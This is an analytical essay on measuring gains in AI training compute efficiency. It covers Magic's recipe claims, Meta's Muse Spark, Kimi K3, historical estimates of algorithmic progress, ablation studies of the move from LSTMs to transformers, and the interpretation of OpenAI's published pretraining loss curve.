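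Testing three models can detect large gains but not small ones. Suppose seed noise gives each of the three measured gains an error of 1.5 percent of compute, as in the LeRoPE runs. The trend in the gain then has an error of about 1 percent for each tenfold increase in compute, and a forecast for a run a thousand times larger than the largest of the three has an error of about 4 percent. A true saving of 3 percent at full scale would be indistinguishable from noise, and some useless changes would appear to save compute.

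This has little effect on the headline figure, because Magic measured that on finished models, with the useless changes included. It would matter for a list of separate gains, which Magic has not published. Magic calls its progress the "multiplicative result" of the changes, but the product of separately measured gains seldom equals the combined gain.

A breakdown would be most useful for the gain between July and September. Magic reports that its recipe became 11 times as efficient between early 2026 and July, then a further 24 times as efficient by September. The July recipe was 21 times as efficient as the company's 2024 recipe, and Magic puts Nemotron 3 Ultra at 24 times on the same scale, so nearly all of the lead over the best open models appeared within about two months. New training text, the repair of a serious fault or a better architecture could each produce such a jump, and each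 would have different implications for a developer hoping to copy it.

### Who could repeat it

An outsider can repeat the baseline half of the comparison. The open models' weights are public, so anyone can recount the parameters and measure the losses on new text. Magic has released neither its models nor its tests. Keeping the tests private protects them from leaking into training data, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how closely they resemble Magic's own corpus.

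Confirming the claim would take two steps. Fireworks or another outside company could run Magic's base model on text of its own choosing, which would establish how good the model is without making the weights public. Checking the compute would require evidence such as the training logs, or at least N and D, because the number of training tokens can't be determined from a finished model. Until someone does both, a fair reading is that Magic's recipe has an advantage of roughly 15 to 50 times over V4 Pro on code and research text, provided that Magic's FLOP count is right.

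### Muse Spark and Kimi K3

Two other claims from 2026 come with far fewer details to check. In April, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) announced that a rebuilt pretraining recipe reached the same capabilities as Llama 4 Maverick, the company's previous model, with "over an order of magnitude less compute". Meta fitted a scaling law to a series of small models and compared the FLOPs needed to reach a set level of performance. It named neither the performance measure nor the size of the small models, so readers can't judge how far it extrapolated the scaling law. *Life After Llama* lists the parameter count, architecture, training data, and training methods among the details Meta did not disclose.

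In July, Moonshot claimed that Kimi K3 improved on Kimi K2 by about 2.5 times in what the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), calls "overall scaling efficiency". The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. According to arxiviq's summary of the report, also titled *Kimi K3*, the figure comes from scaling-law curves. Moonshot's explanations of the gain are inconsistent. Its launch post (Kimi, 2026) credits new architecture together with better training and data recipes, while its model card credits the same 2.5 to the architecture alone. If the launch post is right, a developer who copied only the architecture would get a gain of less than 2.5 times.

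Meta's claimed tenfold gain and Moonshot's claimed 2.5-fold gain are not directly comparable, because the two companies started from models of different quality. Meta started from Llama 4, which critics widely panned, and later admitted using specialized, unreleased versions of it to raise its benchmark scores (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). Moonshot started from Kimi K2, which was among the best open models of its time.

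A weak predecessor raises the multiplier by exactly the amount that it lagged behind. For any third model used as a reference,

M(new over old) = M(new over reference) × M(reference over old)

Magic estimates that Muse Spark is 3.3 times as efficient as Kimi K2. If Muse Spark is also ten times as efficient as Maverick, then Kimi K2 was already three times as efficient as Maverick, three months after Llama 4's release. On a logarithmic scale, about half of Meta's gain was catching up to the efficiency Moonshot had reached in July 2025.

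| Recipe | Multiplier over the developer's own earlier recipe | Multiplier over Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | over 10 (Llama 4 Maverick) | 3.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.5 (Kimi K2) | 2.5 |
| Magic, September 2026 | 505 (its 2024 recipe) | 31 to 58 on the three main tests |

The last column is rough, because the three companies used different tests and the 3.3 is Magic's reading of Meta's results. Even so, Muse Spark and Kimi K3 are much closer together there than in the headline figures. The effect is largest for Magic's figure of 505, since Magic estimates that V4 Pro was already 5.6 times as efficient as Magic's 2024 recipe, and Kimi K2 ten times as efficient.

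By those two estimates, V4 Pro is also a rather weak baseline for training efficiency, although it is newer than Kimi K2 and has a lower loss on all three of Magic's main tests. Kimi K2 gets more out of each FLOP, and the headline gain measured against it would have been 31x on private code instead of 48x. Magic did not measure Kimi K3 directly, but dividing the Kimi K2 figures by Moonshot's 2.5 would give gains over Kimi K3 of 12x on code, 16x on research papers and 23x on mathematical reasoning.

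## Estimating past gains and tracing them to named techniques

Magic, Meta and Moonshot each compared a new recipe with an older one of their choosing. To measure how fast the whole field has improved, researchers have to compare models that many developers built over many years, usually for other purposes. Their estimates of the yearly gain in training efficiency range from 1.7-fold to 60-fold, much of the spread arising because they measured different things.

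### Less compute for the same accuracy

The simplest method is to fix a level of performance and find the least compute that reached it each year. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) did this for image recognition. The target was the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 model whose five best guesses included the right label 79.1 percent of the time on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Hernandez and Brown retrained later designs from public code and calculated the training compute for each by multiplying its FLOPs per image by the number of images it processed before reaching the target.

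By 2019 the best design, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. The compute required had halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold efficiency gain per year. EfficientNet-b0 needed 22 times fewer passes through the data than AlexNet and half the operations per pass. GoogLeNet, an earlier design, needed 11 times fewer passes than AlexNet but 2.6 times the operations per pass, for a net gain of 4.3 times. Hernandez and Brown attribute the 44-fold gain to sparsity, batch normalization, residual connections, architecture search and better scaling.

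Retraining the models showed how much the measured gain depended on training details. AlexNet had come within half a percent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its inventors had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. Lowering the learning rate smoothly instead of in steps often raised a newer design's measured efficiency two- to fourfold, although its final accuracy hardly changed.

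The choice of target can matter far more. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) applied the method at several levels of accuracy, this time counting only a model's single best guess. The compute requirement halved every 7.7 months at 60 percent accuracy, every 5.4 months at 84 percent and every 0.67 months at 88 percent. Over a year, the last rate would be a 250,000-fold gain. Few models get close to record accuracy, and the first to reach it may have used much more compute than necessary, so progress looks enormous when the next model needs less.

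### A regression on language models

Retraining every notable language model of the past decade would take too much compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) instead fitted a formula to published results. It adds the date to the Chinchilla scaling law:

L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y0)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y0))

Here Y is the year of publication and Y0 is a reference year. The rates a and b set how fast the penalties for limited model size and limited data shrink each year with N and D unchanged. Shrinking the data penalty at rate b has the same effect as multiplying the dataset by e^(b/β) every year. Compute is proportional to N times D, so the yearly compute multiplier is exp(a/α + b/β).

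The team gathered about 410 models from 226 papers, each scored on one of three standard texts (two sets of Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank). About 231 had all the necessary numbers, and the main analysis used at most three models per paper. The team tried about 90 versions of the formula and compared how well each predicted the scores of models left out of the fit. The preferred version, which has no floor E, gives a halving time of 6.1 months (90 percent interval 3.3 to 11.3). Pooling the versions gives 7.5 months (95 percent interval 1.7 to 22.5). The paper's summary figure is about eight months, or roughly a threefold gain per year.

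In the preferred fit, a is −0.001, α is 0.083, b is 0.038 and β is 0.030. These values give a yearly multiplier of about 3.5, all of it from the data term. That split is unreliable, because a rose whenever b fell when the team refitted the formula to random draws from the dataset. Only the combined rate was reasonably stable.

A halving time of 7.5 months, continued for the nine years from 2014 to 2023, compounds to a 22,000-fold gain. Later papers often quote the 22,000-fold figure for 2012 to 2023, the period the dataset covers. Ho and colleagues point out that they never observed a gain of even 10,000-fold between any two models. When they directly compared models with nearly the same perplexity, the compute requirement halved every 11.7 months at one perplexity level and every 16.6 months at another, which are gains of only 2.0-fold and 1.7-fold a year.

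Changes in training text can also be mistaken for better algorithms in such a dataset. For one 1.3-billion-parameter model, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality sources to a training set of fixed size lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text from 8.27 to 5.59. If developers began including Wikipedia, later models would look more efficient on this test even if training methods stayed the same.

### Compute and date rise together

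The deeper difficulty is that developers used more compute and better methods at the same time. Suppose that compute quadruples every year and the reducible loss falls by 12 percent a year. Both contribute to the fall, and the share due to better methods depends on the scaling exponent γ:

| Assumed γ | Yearly growth in compute that would explain the whole fall | Gain left for better methods |
|---|---|---|
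| 0.04 | 24× | 6.1× |
| 0.05 | 13× | 3.2× |
| 0.07 | 6.2× | 1.6× |
| 0.09 | 4.1× | 1.03× |

All four rows fit the same history exactly. To choose between them, a researcher needs models from the same year trained with very different amounts of compute, or models from different years trained with similar amounts. The dataset contains some of each, but the scores are noisy.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, adds that even such comparisons can mislead, because laboratories with different methods also choose different compute budgets. The regression assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods in any given year, which is false. According to a comment under *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, DeepMind's Gopher from 2021 matched two families of open models from 2023 on a commonsense test with about a tenth of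 their compute.

If the laboratories with the best methods also train on the most data, the fit overstates the effect of data and understates progress over time. It does the opposite if good methods let laboratories succeed with less data. In Whitfill's simulations, which used the real dataset sizes and dates, the true rate of progress was 45 percent a year. The estimated rate was 16.5 percent when the correlation between data and hidden quality was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5.

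Whitfill compared exponents to judge which error is more likely. Experiments with a fixed recipe give a β of about 0.37, while the regression gives about 0.04, so the rate b/β could be nine times too high. Because this factor applies to the logarithmic growth rate and not to the yearly multiplier, correcting for it would turn a 2.8-fold yearly gain into one of 12 percent, and a 22,000-fold gain into about threefold. Anson Ho, the regression study's first author, called the argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in an Epoch AI newsletter post.

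The factor of nine is probably much too large. The 0.37 comes from a formula with a floor, and the 0.04 from one without. Under the replicated Chinchilla fit, the total loss of a model with 1 billion parameters and 10 billion training tokens falls with data at an exponent of only about 0.06, because most of the loss is floor or due to model size. The two exponents are therefore closer than they look. Ho and colleagues doubt that the missing floor explains the gap, since adding one barely changed their exponents, and instead suspect the narrow range of compute in their data. Neither explanation involves selection bias. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first-pass estimate, and it matters less than the point that the bias could have either sign.

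### Sixfold and sixtyfold

The *Rosetta Stone* paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index avoids part of this problem. It estimates k, the capability gained from more compute, from families of Llama models trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute. Ho and colleagues then used that k to calculate b, the quality of the methods, for other models. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With k at 0.168, that is a compute-efficiency gain of exp(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold, a year.

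The uncertainty is still very large, because each of the three Llama families has only four models. The Llama 2 family gives fourfold a year and the Llama 3.1 family twentyfold, and the intervals together run from 1 to 50. Following the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones gives about ninefold. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, applied a similar idea to the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. Using the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, they got 3.5-fold a year.

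Aaron Scher's estimate is much higher. His analysis, summarized in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each of a dozen levels on an index of benchmark scores, Scher found the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. The median slope is a 16-fold fall in compute per year. A weighted average gives 57-fold, rounded to 60 in the title. Overall, Scher expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

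A critic objected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 drove the result, since their developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Starting from such a model inflates the efficiency gains of its successors. When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44, the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew the claim. But the slopes at the different levels range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, and the weighted average depends heavily on the steepest one. Dropping that level brings the average down to about 25. In a similar case from Epoch AI, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with a fifth of the compute, which compounds to a 240-million-fold gain over twelve months.

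The median is harder to dismiss. Scher checked it by comparing two Qwen models released seven and a half months apart. The later model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, outscored Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the compute. Part of its lead came from reasoning at length before answering, but the base versions of the two models still scored about the same.

Scher asked how quickly the compute needed to reach a known capability falls. This catch-up rate differs from the frontier rate, which is how quickly the best recipe improves. If a company first reaches some level with 10 units of compute when the best recipe would have needed only 2, and the best recipe a year later needs 1, catch-up progress is tenfold but the recipe has improved only twofold. Later developers can also train on the first model's outputs, and they know that the goal is reachable. A regulator who wants to know how soon others could reproduce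 a dangerous capability with little compute needs the catch-up rate, while a forecaster estimating what next year's largest training run will achieve needs the frontier rate.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image models at AlexNet's accuracy, 2012–2019 | 1.7× |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Perplexity of language models, 2012–2023 | about 3× |
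| Whitfill and colleagues | Length of tasks that agents can complete | 3.5× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Benchmark capability of frontier models | 6× (1 to 50) |
| Scher, from MIRI | Least compute for a level already reached, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× |

The two lower estimates for language models mostly reflect pretraining. The higher ones include some gains from post-training but usually don't count the compute it used. In the Epoch AI newsletter, Anson Ho guessed that efficiency across all training stages improved tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. He saw a problem with this guess, because GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, and tenfold a year would make the newer model a million times as efficient even though their architectures are not that different. Better data must account for part of such a gain, and identifying the sources of the rest requires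 experiments on individual techniques.

### What ablations explain

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the sources of the 22,000-fold gain by taking a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and reversing the main changes of the period one at a time. For each reversal, they retuned the learning rate and measured the extra compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Newer technique | What it replaced | Multiplier |
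|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each layer (RMSNorm) | The same normalization after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW | Simple gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a function applied between matrix multiplications | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | under 1.05 |

They also built a "Retro Transformer" that reverses four of these changes at once but keeps AdamW. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern transformer is 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but the measured figure was 1.33. The 7.9-fold combined gain mentioned earlier, for which multiplication predicts 21.7, compares the modern transformer with an LSTM, the leading kind of language model before the transformer. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and stores information about earlier tokens in a fixed number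 of values.

Both comparisons include the same four changes, so they show the same shortfall, with a measured gain of a little over a third of the predicted one. The size of the shortfall also depends on the method. The 1.33 comes from curves fitted to many model sizes, whereas the separate gains come from single training runs. In single runs, the modern version's advantage over the Retro Transformer is 2.7, much closer to the predicted 3.55. The gains do overlap, but perhaps by less than the headline figures suggest.

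Even generous allowances for other improvements leave most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues took rough estimates from other papers of 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models, 3-fold for better datasets and 1.6-fold for tokenizers. Multiplied by the 7.9, these give about 76-fold, a factor of 290 short. A loss of 5.3 is also very high, equivalent to a perplexity of 200, so the comparison involves models that have barely begun to learn the language.

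### LSTMs and transformers at increasing scale

The missing gain could come from techniques that help more as models grow. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained a ladder of transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and one of LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. They swept the learning rate for each kind of model at 11 sizes, assumed a floor of 1.9, and fitted a power law to the best results:

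| Model | Reducible loss |
|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 86.2 × C^(−0.093) |
| Retro Transformer | 74.9 × C^(−0.089) |
| LSTM | 39.7 × C^(−0.067) |

The LSTM's exponent is clearly lower. To match a modern transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The multiplier therefore grows as C^0.39, a factor of 2.4 for each tenfold increase in C. Much of this growth appears within the experiments, where the multiplier rose from 7.9 at a reducible loss of 3.4 to 29 at 2.5. Other researchers had already found that transformers scale more steeply than LSTMs in speech models.

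Gundlach and colleagues treat the gap between the modern and the Retro Transformer as constant, because 0.093 and 0.089 are close. But the difference is about as large as the one Chen and colleagues found between their standard and grown transformers. If it held from the smallest runs up to the budgets of 2023, it would roughly double the gain from the four changes, from 1.33 to about 2.7.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

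The other scale-dependent change is the correction to how developers divided compute between parameters and data. Under Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 rule, model size grows as C^0.73 and data as C^0.27, while under the Chinchilla rule both grow at about the same rate. The two rules nearly agree at the modest compute budgets where Kaplan and colleagues ran their experiments. At larger budgets, the older rule leads developers to train models that are increasingly too large on too little text.

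Gundlach and colleagues calculated the waste by assuming the Chinchilla loss formula is correct and inserting the sizes that Kaplan's rule recommends. They got a multiplier of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, rising roughly with the square root of compute for very large runs. Ho and colleagues had estimated a much smaller gain, 1.25 for GPT-2-scale models and 1.6 for Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM.

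Most of the disagreement disappears once the calculation uses the models that developers really trained. Besiroglu and colleagues' replicated constants lower the gain further:

| Budget | Parameters and tokens | Gain, original constants | Gain, replicated constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 3.2 × 10^23 FLOPs | By Kaplan's rule: 513 billion and 102 billion | 11 | 5.4 |
| GPT-3 | As trained: 175 billion and 300 billion | 3.0 | 1.6 |
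| PaLM, 2.5 × 10^24 FLOPs | By Kaplan's rule: 2.3 trillion and 180 billion | 26 | 10 |
| PaLM | As trained: 540 billion and 780 billion | 3.6 | 1.7 |

Developers favored large models but never went as far as the rule recommended. For the largest models of the time, the correction probably improved compute efficiency by a factor of about 1.6 to 3.6. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge they don't know which rule most developers followed.

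### Reconstructing the total

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, their figure for a notable model in 2023, and combined the gains since 2012:

| Change | Multiplier | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer sized by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and the four smaller changes | 2.6 | 12% |
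| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the total gain. Any error in the Kaplan correction would change how the gain is divided between the first two rows but not the total, because the experiments compared LSTMs with transformers of sensible proportions.

The reconstruction's total is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, but the two figures cover different periods. Adding the rough estimates for data and tokenizers would raise the total to about 17,000, closing most of the gap, and lower the scale-dependent share to 74 percent. Over the eleven years the reconstruction covers, however, a halving time of eight months would compound to about 93,000-fold, which is 28 times the reconstruction's total before the additions and about 5 times the total after them.

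A larger problem is how far the curves must be extrapolated. The largest transformer in the ladder used about 2 × 10^17 FLOPs, so its curve has to extend by a factor of 65,000 to reach 1.3 × 10^22. To match a well-proportioned transformer trained with that much compute, an LSTM would need about 1,300 times as much, or 1.7 × 10^25 FLOPs. That is nearly six times the training compute of Kimi K2 and more than 100 million times that of the largest LSTM in the experiments, and nobody has trained an LSTM on anything like that scale.

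Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the result depends on the gap between the two exponents. When they made the gap a quarter larger or smaller, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOPs fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the exponent without holding any measured point fixed, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The first test is fairer because the second allows curves that don't fit the data. Even so, changing the LSTM's exponent by its stated margin of error, 0.001, changes the total by roughly 40 percent. The share due to scale-dependent changes varies much less, from 84 to 91 percent in the first test.

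The exponent could also be wrong. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but very little time on LSTMs, so better settings at larger sizes might give the LSTM a steeper curve. On the other hand, all the models trained on passages of only 128 tokens. Longer passages would probably favor transformers, which can attend directly to any earlier token.

Training one more LSTM with 10^19 FLOPs, a hundred times the largest run so far, would be a useful check on the extrapolation. The fitted curve predicts a loss of 4.02. The loss should be 3.92 if the gap between the exponents is a quarter smaller and 4.11 if it is a quarter larger, and these differences are far larger than seed noise. The fitted curves imply that this LSTM would match a modern transformer trained with 2 × 10^17 FLOPs, which is within the existing ladder, so the multiplier would be about 49. Gundlach and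 colleagues cite a separate estimate of 20 to 50 at around 10^19 FLOPs. The extrapolation is therefore plausible over the first factor of a hundred in compute, but nobody has tested the remaining factor of a million.

The experiments show that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute within the measured range. They make it likely that the switch from LSTMs to transformers explains a large part of the historical trend. They don't establish the 3,360 figure, which could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

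### The choice of reference algorithm

When a gain depends on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a developer who trains the same mixture-of-experts transformer every year with ever more compute. Its efficiency multiplier over an LSTM grows by about 63 percent a year, because the transformer's advantage increases with scale, but its multiplier over a dense transformer stays at 2, which gives a rate of progress of zero. Zero better describes the developer's research, since the recipe never changed. The 63 percent describes how quickly someone still using LSTMs would fall behind.

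*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses an extreme model to show what this could mean for the future. In the model, capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. While A is below T, every improvement in A raises capability. If T stops growing, capability stops rising at T², once A reaches T. A forecaster who assumed that capability equals A × T would expect progress to continue.

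Steve Byrnes draws a stronger conclusion about the past in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post that relies on an earlier version of the same experiments. Byrnes considers the eight-month halving time mostly an artifact of the method. For example, transformers might beat LSTMs by some factor at the scale of 2018 and by ten times that factor at the scale of 2025. If developers had switched in 2018 and changed nothing afterward, the method would still measure a further tenfold gain by 2025, or 39 percent a year.

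The regression could in principle distinguish steady invention from a few inventions that help more at larger scale, but the data are probably too noisy. One reader argued that it should be able to, because the dataset includes models of many sizes from each year after 2018. If later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the fit should find no progress. But Ho and colleagues tried versions of the formula in which the exponents change over time, and these predicted the left-out models about as well as the version they preferred, so the data are compatible with both explanations. Anson Ho now accepts that scale-dependent gains make nearly all the existing estimates misleading, but he objects that the new experiments extrapolate over five orders of magnitude.

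Byrnes also suspects that Amodei's guess of a fourfold gain per year involves double counting. If a company buys more chips, its utilization may fall from 60 to 40 percent until engineers restore it. The extra chips are already included in the growth of compute, so treating the return to 60 percent as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain would count part of that growth twice.

As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a public project that matches GPT-2 on the CORE benchmarks for $73. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000, so the cost fell 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, software that makes better use of the chips 2.5, better learning methods 5, and better data 8. Only the last two reduce the number of operations, together by 40-fold, or 1.7-fold a year. GPT-2 is small by current standards, so the example has little bearing on gains that appear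 only in large runs.

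## Reading the loss curves that laboratories publish

Outsiders can calculate the training compute of open-weight models because their developers publish parameter and token counts. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish these counts. In late 2026 both companies released the pretraining losses of successive models, but not the compute used to train them. These curves show how much better the models became at predicting text, but readers have to guess how much of the improvement came from larger runs.

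### OpenAI's thirteen models

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published its models' losses on November 22, 2026, to support a proposal for shared limits on AI development. As Kaplan describes it, each laboratory would commit not to go below an agreed loss until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a set milestone. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all scored on the same held-out files from OpenAI's codebase.

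GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A much later model, at about 0.76, began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. A loss of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct token a geometric mean probability of 37 percent. That probability rises to 47 percent at a loss of 0.76 and 50 percent at 0.69.

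Two days later METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an analysis of the curve by Cotra and Denain. They excluded an unreleased internal model and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, which the fit placed in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before the breakpoint and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast.

The sevenfold figure is sensitive to small changes in the slope it divides by, because that slope is close to zero. The loss dropped by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. As thezvi points out, it then changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The first line therefore averages a steep drop and a long flat stretch. If its slope were 0.016 instead of 0.022, the ratio would be 10, and if it were 0.039, the ratio would be 4. METR has since changed its figure to a range of about four to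 ten, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

The thirteen models also come from fewer than thirteen independent pretraining runs. The nearly identical losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 suggest that they share the same base model, or nearly the same one. OpenAI's chart places models by the date of release or evaluation, so a base model that was post-trained a year after pretraining appears a year late.

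### From a fall in loss to effective compute

The scaling law turns a fall in loss from L1 to L2 into a growth in effective compute:

growth in effective compute = ((L1 − E)/(L2 − E))^(1/γ)

For OpenAI's code, nobody outside the company knows the floor E or the exponent γ. The floor of about 1.8 from the Chinchilla data is no help, because it belongs to different text and OpenAI's losses are already about half of it. Suppose the loss starts at 0.90, roughly where it stood before the break, and falls by 0.156 in a year:

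| Exponent γ | E = 0.5 (reducible loss 0.4) | E = 0.3 (reducible loss 0.6) | E = 0 (reducible loss 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 12× | 4.5× | 2.6× |
| 0.15 | 27× | 7.4× | 3.6× |
| 0.10 | 140× | 20× | 6.7× |
| 0.05 | 20,000× | 410× | 45× |

With an exponent of 0.15, the same fall corresponds to a factor of 27 a year in compute if the reducible loss starts at 0.4, and about 7 if it starts at 0.6. The curve covers only about nine months after the break. Over those months the fitted line falls by 0.117, which corresponds to a factor of 10 for the lower starting loss and 4 for the higher.

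The table somewhat overstates the problem, because a lower floor goes with a smaller exponent. The estimate of the year's growth in effective compute depends mostly on the product γ(L − E), the amount the loss falls for each e-fold increase in compute. If that product is 0.06 at the start, the growth is 27-fold with a floor of 0.5, 20-fold with a floor of 0.3 and 17-fold with no floor. OpenAI could therefore remove most of the uncertainty by publishing how much the loss on this code drops when it trains the same recipe with ten times the compute. In the 27-fold case, that drop would be about 0.12.

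GPT-4.5's loss of 0.876 is 0.027 below GPT-4o's, a difference thezvi attributes to GPT-4.5's larger size. With an exponent of 0.15 and a floor between 0.3 and 0.5, that drop corresponds to only 1.4 to 1.6 times the effective compute. OpenAI has not said how much compute GPT-4.5 took. If it took several times as much as GPT-4o, then either the larger run went badly or loss falls much more slowly with compute than in the example. In the second case, the fall in 2026 would correspond to far more than a 27-fold gain in effective compute.

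Effective compute is also not yet an efficiency gain. To get the efficiency multiplier, a reader has to divide the growth in effective compute by the growth in physical compute:

| Growth in physical compute over the year | Efficiency gain if effective compute grew 27× | Efficiency gain if it grew 7.4× |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27× | 7.4× |
| 5× | 5.4× | 1.5× |
| 10× | 2.7× | 0.74× |

The published curve fits both cases. If physical compute increased tenfold, the first case would mean an ordinary year's progress in efficiency, and the second would mean that efficiency declined.

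By the same calculation, the loss fell surprisingly slowly before 2026. A fall of 0.022 a year corresponds to an increase in effective compute of only about 1.3 to 1.5 times. If OpenAI's methods had improved threefold a year, as estimates from public models suggest, the loss should have fallen by 0.06 to 0.09 a year even with no extra compute. Either OpenAI's pretraining methods improved much more slowly than the field's, or the company put less compute into many of its base models, or the measurement misses some of the progress. An explanation of the steep part of the curve should also account for this slower decline.

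### Why the curve steepened

Larger runs are the simplest explanation for the lower loss. OpenAI had probably cut back, since Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says several companies held back because they lacked the compute to scale up pretraining while also serving customers and running experiments, and didn't have enough of it in one place for a large enough run. Once new data centers eased those limits, bigger models would have lowered the loss even with unchanged methods. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same plot with training FLOPs on the horizontal axis, which would test this directly.

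gw (2026), a LessWrong user, argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied everything it had learned in the meantime. Part of the evidence is the timing of a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to METR's breakpoint. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2. Outsiders usually estimate that a very large training run takes three or four months, so OpenAI had time for another, larger run in between.

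This account also fits both estimates above. Two years of progress at threefold a year is a ninefold gain. If OpenAI applied that whole gain at once and also tripled its physical compute, effective compute would rise 27-fold, which matches the higher estimate without any acceleration in research. The ninefold gain alone would be enough to match the lower one. gw calls this account the null hypothesis that other explanations have to beat, without claiming that it is definitely what happened, and criticizes METR for leaving it out of the report. The criticism is reasonable, since the account would explain both the flat stretch and the steep one.

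AI systems may also have sped up the research itself. Coding agents improved greatly over the same period, and Pachocki thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, similar to the one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. But that would be after the fall in loss that needs explaining. AI could still have contributed in smaller ways, such as by running more experiments or fixing software faster. In 2027, the curve should flatten if the fall came from a backlog, which would run out, but stay steep if it came from faster research. The internal model that METR left out lies below GPT-6.2, so the fall had not stopped by November. That does little to distinguish the two explanations, because gw also expects several overlapping increases in scale.

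A tokenizer change is a weaker explanation for the 2026 drop in loss. The published losses may not correct for OpenAI's switch from cl100k, the tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to o200k for GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has about twice the vocabulary, so it tends to split the same text into fewer tokens, with a higher loss per token. If it produced 5 percent fewer tokens on this code, the uncorrected losses from GPT-4o onward would be about 0.045 too high, which is as much as the loss falls in two years at the slow rate. The error could therefore make the flat stretch look flatter and inflate the ratio of the two slopes. But the switch came almost two years before the break. To produce the 2026 drop, OpenAI would have needed a second change, to a tokenizer that splits the same files into about 21 percent more tokens.

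The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artifact of the measurement, partly because newer models train on more code. Ivanov's test on open-weight models weakens this objection, but those models came from many developers. A single company could still bend its own curve by suddenly raising the share of code in its training data.

OpenAI also admits that its held-out set is small. If the set had only 100,000 tokens and the per-token losses had a standard deviation of 2, the sampling error would be about 0.006. That is far smaller than the fall of 0.156, so chance alone could hardly have produced the break. But it is more than a quarter of the annual decline at the earlier rate, so it adds to the doubt about the sevenfold ratio.

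Cotra and Denain discuss what additional data would help to interpret the curve. The calculations above suggest what each explanation would need:

| Explanation | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| Larger runs | Parameters, tokens and FLOPs for each base model |
| A backlog of research applied at once | The efficiency of OpenAI's best recipe in each quarter since 2023, measured on small models |
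| Research sped up by AI | The same series, with a record of which changes AI systems found or tested |
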